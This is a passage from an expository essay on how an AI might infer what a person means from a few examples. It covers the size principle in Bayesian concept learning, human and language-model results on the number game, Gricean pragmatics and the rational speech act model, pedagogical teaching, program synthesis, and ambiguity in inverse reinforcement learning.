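The size principle explains why the ratings were sometimes sharp and sometimes gradual. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only seven powers of two, counting 1, so one example favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 7 to 1. With four examples, the ratio is about 2,600 to 1, and a single rule determines every rating. For 16, 23, 19 and 20, the interval from 16 to 23 has eight members and the interval from 15 to 24 has ten, so the four examples favour the shorter interval by only 2.4 to 1. Many overlapping intervals stay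 plausible, and averaging over them makes the ratings change gradually.

The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. Without the size principle, it accounted for 74%. It did worst, at 47%, when it used only the smallest category that fit instead of averaging.

Later evidence from many more people is less favourable to the Bayesian model. Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi collected judgements from 606 people on 255 sets of one to four examples. In Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, the Bayesian model's predictions on 51 of those sets correlated with people's answers at 0.66, accounting for about 44% of the variation. A small neural network that was trained to imitate the Bayesian model and then tuned on people's answers to 178 other sets reached 0.81. A network that learned from the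 human answers alone reached 0.54.

Lake and his co-authors also tried to repair the Bayesian model directly. Fitting a separate prior for each candidate barely helped, raising the correlation to 0.67. When they also let the likelihoods vary freely, it rose to 0.78. This suggests that much of the error comes from the assumption that people treat examples as uniform random draws. The size principle predicts people's judgments well when one small category stands out, as in Tenenbaum's trials, but it seems less accurate for less clear-cut sets.

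### Three Dalmatians

Learning a new word poses the same problem as learning which blocks to keep. Someone who hears the word "fep" applied to a Dalmatian can't tell whether it means Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Xu and Tenenbaum told 22 adults that they were helping a puppet who spoke another language. On each trial, the adults saw one or three photographs of things a made-up word applied to, then picked out other things it applied to from 24 photographs. The objects were animals, vegetables and vehicles.

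After seeing one example, such as a Dalmatian, people chose 96% of the narrow matches (other Dalmatians), 76% of the middle matches (other dogs) and 9% of the broad matches (other animals). After seeing three Dalmatians, they chose 95% of the narrow matches but only 16% of the middle ones. After seeing three different dogs, they chose 91% of the middle matches and 4% of the broad ones, and after seeing three different animals, they chose 87% of the broad ones.

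The second and third Dalmatians are also dogs and animals, so they rule nothing out. A learner that only eliminates candidates, like Mitchell's version space, would give the same answers after three Dalmatians as after one. Tenenbaum and Xu (2000), in *Word learning as Bayesian inference*, an earlier paper with nearly the same design, calculated how much the size principle would change those answers. Nobody knows how many dogs there are, so they estimated the size of each category from people's judgments of how dissimilar its members were. One Dalmatian favoured "Dalmatians" over "dogs" by about 4 to 1, and three favoured it by about 65 to 1.

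Spencer, Perone and colleagues reported in 2011 that several examples of a narrow kind made people generalise narrowly only when all the examples were visible at once. Showing them one after another removed the effect, even with six examples. The researchers attribute the narrowing to attention, memory and visual comparison.

A separate experiment tested whether people take into account how the examples were picked. Adults in Xu and Tenenbaum's original version saw three objects of the same narrow kind. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word picked all three. In the other, the teacher picked only the first, and the learner chose the other two as guesses and heard both were right. The evidence was of the same kind in both conditions, but people generalised more narrowly when the teacher had picked all three, as the theory predicts.

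Lewis and Frank repeated this experiment five times in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*. All five results went in the predicted direction, but only two were statistically reliable. When they pooled their results with the original data, the effect size was 0.53, about a third of the 1.49 found with the original 14 adults. Their largest replication, with 347 people, gave 0.71. So people take account of how examples were picked, but less than the first study suggested. An AI that applied the size principle at full strength would probably read more into a handful of examples than most people would. One way to reduce this effect is to average over the two procedures, as in the 59% figure for the blocks.

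### Language models on the same tasks

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the 255 sets to o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. For each set, they asked about every number from 1 to 100 and averaged ten runs. After one example, the model mostly accepted only that number, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that shared a property with it. The gap narrowed with more examples. With four, o1-mini's answers matched the Bayesian model's about as closely as people's did.

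The researchers then changed parts of the Bayesian model to see which version best matched the answers from o1-mini and from people, on a scale where 0 means identical answers and 1 means completely different ones. The best version for o1-mini ignored the prior and used only the category with the maximum likelihood. It scored 0.42, against 0.56 for the standard model. For people, that version was the worst, at 0.66 against 0.36 for the standard model. It fits people poorly because, when the only example is 43, the interval containing only 43 has a likelihood of 1. Without a prior, no other category can beat that interval, so the model accepts only 43.

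People's answers fitted about equally well without the size principle (0.33) and with it (0.36), where lower scores are better. Tuning the standard model's settings improved its score to 0.30. These results agree with the evidence from Lake and his co-authors that the assumption of uniform random draws describes people only loosely.

Bazigaran and Sohn also tried DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA-3-8B and a version of GPT-4o, which generalised less systematically than o1-mini. All four models are old by late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a number-game test of the models of 2026, so it is unclear whether they have the same weakness.

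An experiment on other models of that period suggests a remedy. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, on the number game and on a version with cities. Given 93, 43, 83 and 53, people strongly prefer the category "ends in 3" to the broader category "odd". When the researchers asked only whether the program that produced the examples would also produce another number, they found no strong evidence that the models shared this preference for the narrower category. When the prompt first listed relevant properties of each number, such as "even" or "divisible by 3", the models leaned towards the smaller category, and GPT-4o's answers to the number game matched people's almost perfectly.

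The models apparently knew the relevant facts, because the researchers found no link between gaps in that knowledge and the missing effect. Listing the candidates in the prompt did help. This is a reason for an AI that must continue someone's sorting to write down the candidates before weighing them.

Language models look more human when every example has a label. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) used a task very similar to the blocks task. The objects varied in size, colour and shape, and the learner had to work out which ones were "wudsy". The rule might be "blue", "blue or small, but not both" or "the only medium-sized object in its set". Across four experiments, language models fitted people's behaviour at least as well as Bayesian models with built-in logical operations. Because the learner is told whether each object is wudsy,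 the size principle doesn't apply, and the order in which people try out rules depends mostly on their prior. The results are compatible with a model that has a fairly human prior over rules but still infers too little from how examples were picked.

### Where a human-like prior could come from

A prior can favour short rules. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) describes a well-known example, which the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman and his colleagues published in 2008. A grammar generates logical rules through a series of random choices, and a rule's prior is the probability that the grammar produces it. Longer rules need more choices, so their priors are lower.

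For example, a grammar for the blocks might build a rule by picking one of the six feature values (red, blue, round, square, large or small) at random, then stopping with probability 1/2. If it continues, it picks one of the four values of the two unused features, and again stops with probability 1/2. The probability of "red" is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. The probability of "red and round" is 2 × 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/48, with the 2 included because the words can come in either order. "Red" is therefore four times as probable as "red and round" before any examples are seen. Each red round example drawn from the category doubles the odds of "red and round" relative to "red". "Red" leads by 2 to 1 after one draw, the two rules are level after two, and "red and round" leads by 2 to 1 after three.

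Tenenbaum and Xu instead built a prior from similarity judgements. Nine of their participants rated how alike pairs of objects were, and a standard program turned the ratings into a tree of nested groups. The more distinct a group was from the next larger one, the higher its prior. The group of all the dogs in the study got more than six times the prior of the much less distinct group just below it. With this prior, the model accounted for 93% of the variation in how people extended the new words. Adding a preference for middle-level categories, such as "dog" and "truck", raised that to 98%.

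That study covered a few dozen objects, but researchers have since collected similarity judgements on a much larger scale with the *odd-one-out* task. A person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't fit, which shows they consider the other two the most alike. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) scored image models by how often they made the same choice as people.

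*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained models on human odd-one-out choices. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, people picked the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models picked the cat because they relied more on background colour and texture. A public dataset already held millions of human choices, but it covered only a few thousand pictures, and large models trained directly on it overfitted and lost earlier skills. The researchers therefore trained a small add-on to one model and left the rest of it unchanged. They used this "teacher" to generate millions of human-like choices about a million other pictures, then trained other models on those choices.

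*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports tests of its models on new triplets at three levels of abstraction. At one level, all the models agreed with people on 66% to 69% of the triplets after training. The highest-scoring model had been the worst before training, at about 35%, where guessing would score 33%. The human reliability score at that level was 62%. A model can exceed that score by predicting the most popular answer, since individual people often choose a different one. The trained models were also better at learning a new category from a single picture, which is the task an AI faces when it has only one sorted example.

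A prior of this kind describes people in general, but the AI needs to know what one principal meant. Someone choosing photographs for a calendar may want to group the fox and the starfish by background colour. The odd-one-out choices would make that grouping improbable, so the principal's own examples would have to outweigh them.

### Concepts before values

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that an AI needs human-like concepts before anyone can give it human values. Their analogy is an adult sharing juice with a young child who believes that a taller glass always holds more. Both may want equal shares and still disagree about what is fair. The researchers also argue that using the same words is not enough, because a classifier can attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background. They propose using experiments on how people learn and adjust concepts to set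 a standard for machines.

An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), made the argument more precise. In its example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through an unlocked building, but she thinks all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the unlocked building would conclude that she likes fast food better.

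The researchers simulated this in small mazes where some blocks had passages through them. One program inferred only which goal the walker preferred. Another inferred the preference together with whether the walker understood the passages:

P(preference, understanding | path) ∝ P(path | preference, understanding) × P(preference, understanding)

When a walker didn't understand the passages and so reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, the first program inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the second inferred the right one. The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people, whose answers were much closer to the second program's.

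An AI could make the same mistake with the blocks if it assumes that the principal has normal colour vision. If a principal who can't distinguish red from blue sorts by shape, the AI would conclude that the principal doesn't care about colour. But the principal might care a great deal, for instance if a customer had asked for red blocks.

These results support taking a person's concepts into account, but they don't show that concepts have to come first. The program that succeeded inferred both at once. Yudkowsky also gives a reason to doubt a strict order, since he argues that what people count as a smile already depends on their values. An AI could learn ordinary categories such as "dog" from similarity judgements alone, but probably not categories such as "harm" or "fair share".

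### When the simplest concept is the wrong one

Most of these priors favour concepts that are simple in some sense, but the simplest concept that fits is often not the one the person meant. A network can detect a patch of snow more easily than a wolf, and a cloudy sky more easily than a tank. Rules that are short in a formal language can mislead too. After the examples 66 and 78, the standard number-game model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 53%, but Lake and his co-authors found that most people miss that rule or find it unconvincing. Their tuned network relied on "even", "odd" and the last digit much more than the Bayesian model did.

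One reply is that the AI should measure simplicity in human terms. The odd-one-out training in effect does this by moving models away from background colour and texture. Measuring simplicity this way helps with "multiples of 6", since an AI can learn that people think of last digits first. It helps less with the wolf example, because "snow" is as ordinary a concept as "wolf", so the AI also needs to know what people usually collect photographs of.

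Another reply is that evidence can outweigh the prior. Suppose the prior favours "snow" over "wolf" by 100 to 1, and the principal mislabels one photograph in ten. Each labelled photograph of a wolf on grass then favours "wolf" by 9 to 1, so three of them favour it by 729 to 1, which is enough to overturn the prior. This can happen only if "wolf" is on the list of candidates and the principal has labelled such photographs.

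The size principle can help even if every wolf in the collection stands in snow. Suppose the collection has ten times as many snowy photographs as wolf photographs, and the principal draws examples at random from the intended category. If that category were "snow", only one example in ten would contain a wolf. Each example with a wolf therefore favours "wolf" by 10 to 1, and three of them outweigh the same prior. An ordinary classifier doesn't use this evidence, because it is trained only to label each example correctly.

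If two concepts apply to exactly the same photographs in the collection, neither kind of evidence can distinguish them, so the choice between them depends only on the prior.

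## Reading words and examples as chosen to inform

A principal who wants to be understood rarely picks examples at random. Someone who meant "red" and had a red square block within reach would probably show that one, since a red round block might suggest that shape matters too. If the principal shows the round block instead, the AI can consider whether they chose it because shape matters. Linguists call the study of such inferences *pragmatics*.

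### Grice on conversation

The standard account comes from *Logic and Conversation*, by the British philosopher Paul Grice (1975). In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter praises the student's English and regular attendance but doesn't mention his ability in philosophy, so the reader concludes that he is no good at it. The teacher knows the student's work, knows that the reader wants to hear about it, and wouldn't have written if he were unwilling to help. The best explanation for the omission is that he has an opinion he would rather not write down.

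Grice's general principle is that people contribute what the purpose of their conversation requires. They normally give enough information but not too much, say what they believe and have evidence for, stay relevant, and speak clearly. A listener who assumes this can infer from what someone said what they must have been thinking.

The same reasoning applies to actions. If someone mending a car needs four screws, they expect a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Likewise, putting a block in a bin can convey more than that the block belongs there.

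Grice describes how these inferences can fail. A speaker can cancel one, as a principal does by saying "I'm just grabbing whatever is nearest". A speaker may also have nothing better to offer. Someone who asks where a friend lives and hears "somewhere in the South of France" should conclude that the speaker doesn't know the town. Similarly, a principal may give a poor example because they have no better one.

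### The rational speech act model

The cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the *rational speech act* model, which turns Grice's informal account into three calculations. In the equations below, c is a candidate and m is a message, which can be a word or an example.

The *literal listener* rules out whatever the message contradicts and otherwise keeps the prior:

P_literal(c | m) ∝ P(c) if m is true of c, and 0 otherwise

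The speaker prefers messages that would lead this listener to the right candidate, minus any cost of producing them:

P_speaker(m | c) ∝ exp(α × [ln P_literal(c | m) − cost(m)])

The *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule, using the speaker's choices as the likelihood:

P_pragmatic(c | m) ∝ P_speaker(m | c) × P(c)

The number α is the speaker's *rationality*. At α = 0 the speaker picks a true message at random, and as α grows the speaker settles on the most informative one. If all messages take the same effort and α = 1, the speaker chooses each message in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would assign to the right candidate after hearing it.

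Suppose the AI considers only "red" and "red and round", with equal priors, and the principal shows it one red round block. A literal listener would give each candidate a probability of 1/2 after seeing a red round block, but would be certain of "red" after seeing a red square one. A speaker who means "red" therefore gives each of the two red round blocks a weight of 1/2 and each of the two red square blocks a weight of 1. The weights sum to 3, so the chance of showing this block is (1/2)/3 = 1/6. A speaker who means "red and round" can choose only between the two red round blocks, so the chance of showing this one is 1/2. Bayes' rule then gives "red and round" a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4.

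| How the principal came to show the block | Chance of this block under "red" | Chance under "red and round" | Posterior of "red and round" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked at random from all eight, then labelled | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Drew at random from the category | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Chose to inform, α = 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Chose to inform, α = 2 | 1/10 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Chose to inform, α = 4 | 1/34 | 1/2 | 17/18 |

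Setting α to 0 gives the same answer as the random draw, so the size principle is the special case in which the principal makes no effort to be helpful. In the earlier example with four candidates and two red round blocks, "red and round" had a probability of 64% under random draws. The probability rises to 77% if the principal chose the pair to inform, with α = 1.

These figures all depend on what else the principal could have shown. If the red square blocks were at the bottom of the box, and were hard enough to reach that their weight was halved, the 3/4 would drop to 2/3. If the principal could reach only the two red round blocks, it would drop to 1/2, because they would have shown one of those whatever they meant. An AI that doesn't know which blocks were within reach can easily infer too much from the choice.

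The result also depends on which question the principal was answering. Grice asks speakers only for as much information as "the current purposes of the exchange" require. To include this in the model, we replace the literal listener's probability for the exact candidate with its total probability for every candidate that answers the question in the same way:

informativeness of m = ln Σ P_literal(c′ | m), summed over the candidates c′ that give the same answer as c

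Suppose the AI has asked, "Does colour matter?" The answer is yes whether the principal means "red" or "red and round", so a principal who means "red" has no reason to prefer a square block. They would show any of the four red blocks with equal probability, and the posterior of "red and round" falls back to 2/3. Grice remarks that people often give information, like money, without knowing what the recipient will use it for. An example that the principal chose to answer a question about colour can mislead an AI that later uses it to decide about shape.

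### Testing the model with words

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, tested the model on 745 people online. Each person saw three objects and divided 100 points among the possible answers to one question. Some played the speaker and bet on which of two words someone would use for a particular object. Others played the listener and bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". A separate group was told only that the speaker had used an unknown word. Their bets measured how much each object stood out on its own, and the model used them as its prior.

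A red square block, a red round block and a blue round block are on the table, and the principal says "the red one", which fits two of them. A speaker who wanted the red square block could have said "square", which fits only that block, so with α = 1 they would say "red" only one time in three. A speaker who wanted the red round block has no single word that fits only that block, and would say "red" half the time. If neither red block stands out, the probability that the principal wants the round one is therefore 60%.

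The model's predictions correlated with people's bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. Some of this agreement was easy to achieve, because a word sometimes fitted only one object or did not fit a given object. When Frank and Goodman removed the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation for listeners fell to 0.87.

Even that figure overstates how much listeners reason about speakers. In later web games of the same kind, speakers again chose informative words, but listeners rarely took this into account, and the full model fitted their answers no better than the literal-listener model did. In most of the cases where pragmatic reasoning was possible, the full model predicted that listeners would behave literally. This matters less for an AI than for psychology, because the AI is the listener and the person is the speaker. The AI needs evidence that speakers are informative, and the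 later games also provided that.

### Teaching by example

When people teach, they choose examples for a learner who knows that they are teaching. In Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, the teacher and the learner each reason about the other:

P_teacher(examples | candidate) ∝ P_learner(candidate | examples)^α

P_learner(candidate | examples) ∝ P_teacher(examples | candidate) × P(candidate)

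Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what the learner would infer, then work out what a teacher would show that learner, and repeat until nothing changes. For the red round block with α = 1, the odds of "red and round" against "red" start at 1 to 1, then go to 3 to 1, 5 to 1, 7 to 1 and so on, so in the limit the learner is certain of "red and round". The 3/4 in the table comes from stopping after one round. Experiments are needed to find out how many rounds people actually go through.

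Shafto and colleagues asked 73 students to play a game about a hidden rectangle on a board. Students acting as teachers helped a learner find it by marking points as inside or outside. The model predicts that teachers will place inside points at the corners, which show how far the rectangle extends, and outside points just beyond the edge. As predicted, after adjusting for area, 87% of the teachers' inside points were in the corners, and 97% of their outside points were in the band nearest the rectangle.

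Learners mostly drew the matching conclusions. When they saw two inside points and believed that a teacher had picked them, they drew a rectangle with those points near its corners, but learners who had picked the points themselves did not. Contrary to the model, when one point was inside and one outside, learners put the inside point near a corner only if they had already taken a turn as the teacher.

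Another experiment separately varied how the examples were chosen and how learners believed they were chosen. Researchers showed 28 people a collection of 27 lines of different lengths and asked them to choose three to teach someone else about it. Nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long line. Then 84 other people saw three lines, either chosen by one of these teachers or sampled at random. They were told either that a teacher had chosen the lines or that the lines were random, and for half of them this was false.

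People accepted a narrower range of new lines when they believed that a teacher had chosen the three example lines. A teacher would have included the extremes, so anything much longer or shorter probably didn't belong. People who saw random lines but believed that a teacher had picked them accepted the narrowest range. Three random lines tend to be close in length, and these learners mistook that small spread for the full range. An AI that treats a principal's casual examples as a careful lesson would make the same mistake.

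Neural networks can also learn to pick good teaching examples without human data. Two networks that learn to communicate by training together may develop a private code, in which a picture of a giraffe could stand for "dog". Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, avoided this by first training a student network on random examples, then training a teacher network to pick examples for that fixed student. In one task, with shapes that varied in size, colour, form and border, the teacher network learned to pick two shapes that shared only the features that defined the concept. To teach "red" with the blocks, that strategy would pair the large red round block with the small red square one. Of the 27 rules that join features with "and", only "red" and "any block" fit both. The large and small red round blocks would also fit "round" and "red and round".

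Demonstrations can be ambiguous in the same way. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) describes a simulation in which one robot arm shows another how to arrange three blocks. The red and green blocks start side by side, with the blue one further away. If the goal is to have blue next to green, the obvious move is to carry the blue block over, but that also puts it next to red. Carrying the green block to the blue one instead makes the goal clear.

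Special training rewarded the teacher for demonstrations from which it could have identified its own goal, and rewarded the learner for attempts from which it could have identified its own. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the learner identified the goal in 31% of test demonstrations when neither had this training, 50% when only the teacher had it, 61% when only the learner had it, and 69% when both did. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the gap between neither and both was smaller, at 75% and 85%. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call their learner pragmatic, but it contains no model of the teacher. Its advantage comes from acting in ways that reveal its own goals, so the experiment doesn't test the three equations above.

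### Programs from a few examples

The clearest practical tests come from *program synthesis*, where a system writes a program from examples of what it should do. Suppose a spreadsheet user shows that "Richard Feynman" should become "Mr Feynman". A system with no preferences among programs may write one that prints "Mr Feynman" every time. One real system discouraged fixed text, so it took the "r" in "Mr" from the "R" of "Richard" and turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

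Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, tried replacing such hand-made preferences with a model of the user. In their example, an unbroken bar covers some of the cells in a row of four, and the user marks the two middle cells as covered. Four bars fit, and a literal listener gives each of them 25%. The pragmatic listener gives 31% to the bar that covers exactly those two cells, which is the right answer, and 28%, 21% and 19% to the longer ones. The right answer's lead is small because the modelled user has α = 1 and chooses one example at a time.

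The full system had a list of 17,976 programs, each drawing a pattern of coloured chickens, pigs and pebbles on a seven-by-seven grid. Forty-eight people had to communicate ten patterns to a literal robot and the same ten to a pragmatic one by placing symbols on an empty grid. After each symbol, the robot displayed its best guess. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier to work with. Several said afterwards that they could give it the corners of a pattern and it would infer the size, whereas the literal robot needed pebbles around the outside to show where the pattern stopped.

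The pragmatic robot's gain came from the users' choice of squares, not from the size principle. Every program puts exactly one symbol on each of the 49 squares, so each program has 49 true examples, and a randomly chosen example is equally likely under every program it fits.

*The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) repeated the comparison with *regular expressions*, which are patterns, such as "any number of 1s followed by a single 0", that describe sets of strings. Thirty people, most of them graduate students, each tried to convey four expressions to both kinds of system. Half could give only strings that matched the expression, and the others could also give ones that didn't.

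| Examples allowed | Tasks completed with the literal system | Tasks completed with the pragmatic system |
|---|---|---|
| Matching strings only | 29 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Matching and non-matching strings | 58 of 60 | 59 of 60 |

The literal system chose at random among the expressions that fit the examples. Matching strings can never rule out a broader expression, and one expression on the list matched everything, so in 23% of tasks people used every matching string and still failed. Non-matching strings solved this problem, but participants found them mentally demanding to think up. Even when they could use them, they started with a matching string in 87% of tasks. With the pragmatic system, participants hardly needed non-matching strings and gave a median of two examples per task, compared with five for the literal system.

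Unlike the grid study, this one doesn't show that the system has to model the user's choices. A narrower expression matches fewer strings, so the size principle would also have favoured it, and Vaithilingam and colleagues compared their system only with random choice.

Both systems worked from short lists because the method compares every program with every possible example. The regular-expression system handled 350 expressions and 2,047 strings. A language model could propose a shorter list, but the number games of Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that it would need to be prompted to consider how someone chose the examples. For the blocks, the prompt could list the other blocks the principal could have shown next to each candidate.

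### When the principal is not teaching

These methods assume that the person chose their examples to inform. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when that assumption is false. They call a person *literal* if the person just does the task and *pedagogic* if the person acts in order to teach. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic. The literal robot still uses Bayes' rule, so it is more capable than the literal listener, which only rules out possibilities.

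In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees someone take the pavement. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes the person is literal concludes that grass is forbidden with probability 2/3, while one that assumes the person is pedagogic is certain of it. That certainty is unjustified if the person was just on their way somewhere.

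Milli and Dragan prove a general result. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that the human and the robot share when the human behaves as H and the robot as R. H₀ is the literal human and R₀ is the robot's best response to H₀. H₁ is the pedagogic human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ is the robot's best response to H₁. Then:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁

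U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does

U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀

It follows that U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), meaning that a robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal person does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher. The proof holds for any task and any two neighbouring levels of reasoning, so it also covers a robot that assumes 5 to 1 in the blocks example when the principal's behaviour justifies only 3 to 1.

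The proof assumes that the person and the robot want the same outcome, that the robot responds perfectly to the person it imagines, and that teaching doesn't make things worse with a literal robot. The person doesn't have to be rational in any other way.

The theorem alone doesn't show that assuming a literal human is safer, because it ranks the payoffs of the two mismatched pairs, not the payoff lost through each mistake. Suppose the payoffs are 100 for a pedagogic human with a pedagogic robot, 60 for a pedagogic human with a literal robot, 55 when both are literal, and 50 for a literal human with a pedagogic robot. These numbers satisfy all three inequalities. Wrongly assuming the human is literal lowers the payoff by 40, while wrongly assuming the human is pedagogic lowers it by only 5. With these payoffs, a robot that can't tell which kind of human it has should assume a pedagogic one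 whenever the chance of that is above one in nine.

The experimental evidence is a stronger reason for caution. Milli and Dragan used recordings from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned whatever a learner would score after watching them, and these people often looped over safe tiles or visited extra colours to show which colours were safe. Each robot then had to infer the reward function from the moves.

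As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were teaching, although that difference was not statistically reliable. This was surprising because researchers had fitted the pedagogic robot's model to these same demonstrations. With simulated people who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one.

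Differences between people are part of the explanation. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

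An obvious reply is that the AI needn't assume either kind of person. It can infer the principal's habits together with their meaning:

P(candidate, habit | examples) ∝ P(examples | candidate, habit) × P(candidate) × P(habit)

If the principal is equally likely to draw at random from the category or to teach by choosing with α = 1, one red round block gives "red and round" a probability of 71%, between the 2/3 for random choice and the 3/4 for teaching. The AI can also learn which they do from earlier tasks whose answers it now knows. When the principal meant "red", each square block they showed favours teaching by 4 to 3, and each round one favours random choice by 3 to 2. Even if the principal does teach this way, the AI would need about 40 such tasks on average before the evidence favoured teaching by 10 to 1. It would be quicker for the principal to say that they picked the examples to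 show the rule.

Milli and Dragan tested a version of this reply. They gave the pedagogic robot a model in which people mix teaching with ordinary behaviour. It predicted the recorded moves far better than either pure model, but the robot's guesses about the reward function didn't improve. They also used nine invented observations to prove that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want. People with one goal do A, A and B, and people with another do B, B, C, C, C and C. A model that matches these frequencies gives B a probability of 1/3 under both goals, so with equal priors, seeing B doesn't help identify the goal. A model that wrongly raises B to 2/3 under the second goal predicts the behaviour less well but identifies the goals better overall. The second goal is twice as common in the data, so the equal priors are wrong, and the model's error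 helps only because it happens to correct for them.

The program-synthesis studies found that real people did better with a pragmatic system, but the grid experiment found no such benefit. The difference may come from feedback. In both synthesis studies, people saw the system's guess after every example, so they could correct a wrong inference with one more example and learn what the system would read into their choices. In the grid experiment, people performed for a learner they never saw, and the robots interpreted the recordings afterwards. An AI can give similar feedback by showing its current guess while the principal is still sorting. If it is working from a folder of old examples, it has less reason to read them as chosen to inform.

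## Inferring what is valued when many reward functions fit

People do most things without meaning to teach anyone. A principal who tidies a room just because they want it tidy still shows what they care about, and an AI that infers this could tidy rooms the principal has never entered. Researchers usually represent what someone wants as a *reward function*, R(s, a, s′), which gives points for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. They usually multiply those points by a *discount* γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that later points count for less.

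*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses Bayes' rule to infer a reward function R from behaviour. Calculating the likelihood, P(behaviour | R), requires a model of how people act on what they want. A common assumption is that people choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes.

Another method shows a person two clips of behaviour and asks which is better. Developers have trained many chatbots in a similar way. If the clips earn G₁ and G₂ points in total, the usual model is

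P(first clip preferred) = e^G₁ / (e^G₁ + e^G₂)

With a difference of one point, people prefer the better clip 73% of the time, and with two points, 88%.

With either method, more than one reward function can fit the evidence, even with unlimited evidence. Some differences between these functions never affect what an AI should do, but others matter as soon as the AI enters a new room.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

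Doubling every reward leaves the best plan unchanged. *Potential shaping* is a less obvious change with the same property. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, and defines a new reward function:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms pay for entering situations where Φ is high and charge for leaving them. Over a whole course of action, with the discount applied, they add up to

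[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels with a term in the next bracket. Since s₀ is the starting situation, every plan from there gains or loses the same amount, so the best plan stays the best.

For example, suppose a helper earns 1 point for dropping a red block in a box, and γ is 0.9. Picking up the block and dropping it in is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Now let Φ be 5 while the helper holds a red block and 0 otherwise. Picking up the block earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points and dropping it in earns 1 − 5 = −4, so the total is still 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9. Holding the block forever earns a total of 0, because the helper loses half a point on each step after the pickup, and those discounted losses add up to the 4.5 points it earned by picking up the block.

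Andrew Ng and his colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which plans are best, in any environment. The same plans are therefore best under the second function as under the first, although someone reading the second might think the helper loves picking up blocks and hates putting them away. An AI doesn't need to know which of these functions is the "real" one.

### Equivalence classes

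Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out when such ambiguity is harmless. They treat a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the evidence it would produce. Two reward functions are in the same *equivalence class* if f(R₁) = f(R₂), so each source partitions the reward functions much as a sorting rule partitions the blocks. A use of the reward function, such as finding the best plan, is another function, g. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if

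f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In other words, every function in a class must serve the purpose equally well. The table gives some of their results for a single fixed environment.

| Unlimited evidence of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Which actions are best in each situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| How often a person who makes mistakes takes each action | Potential shaping, and changes that average out over chance outcomes |
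| Comparisons of clips of any length, with mistakes | Only the rewards for events that can't happen |
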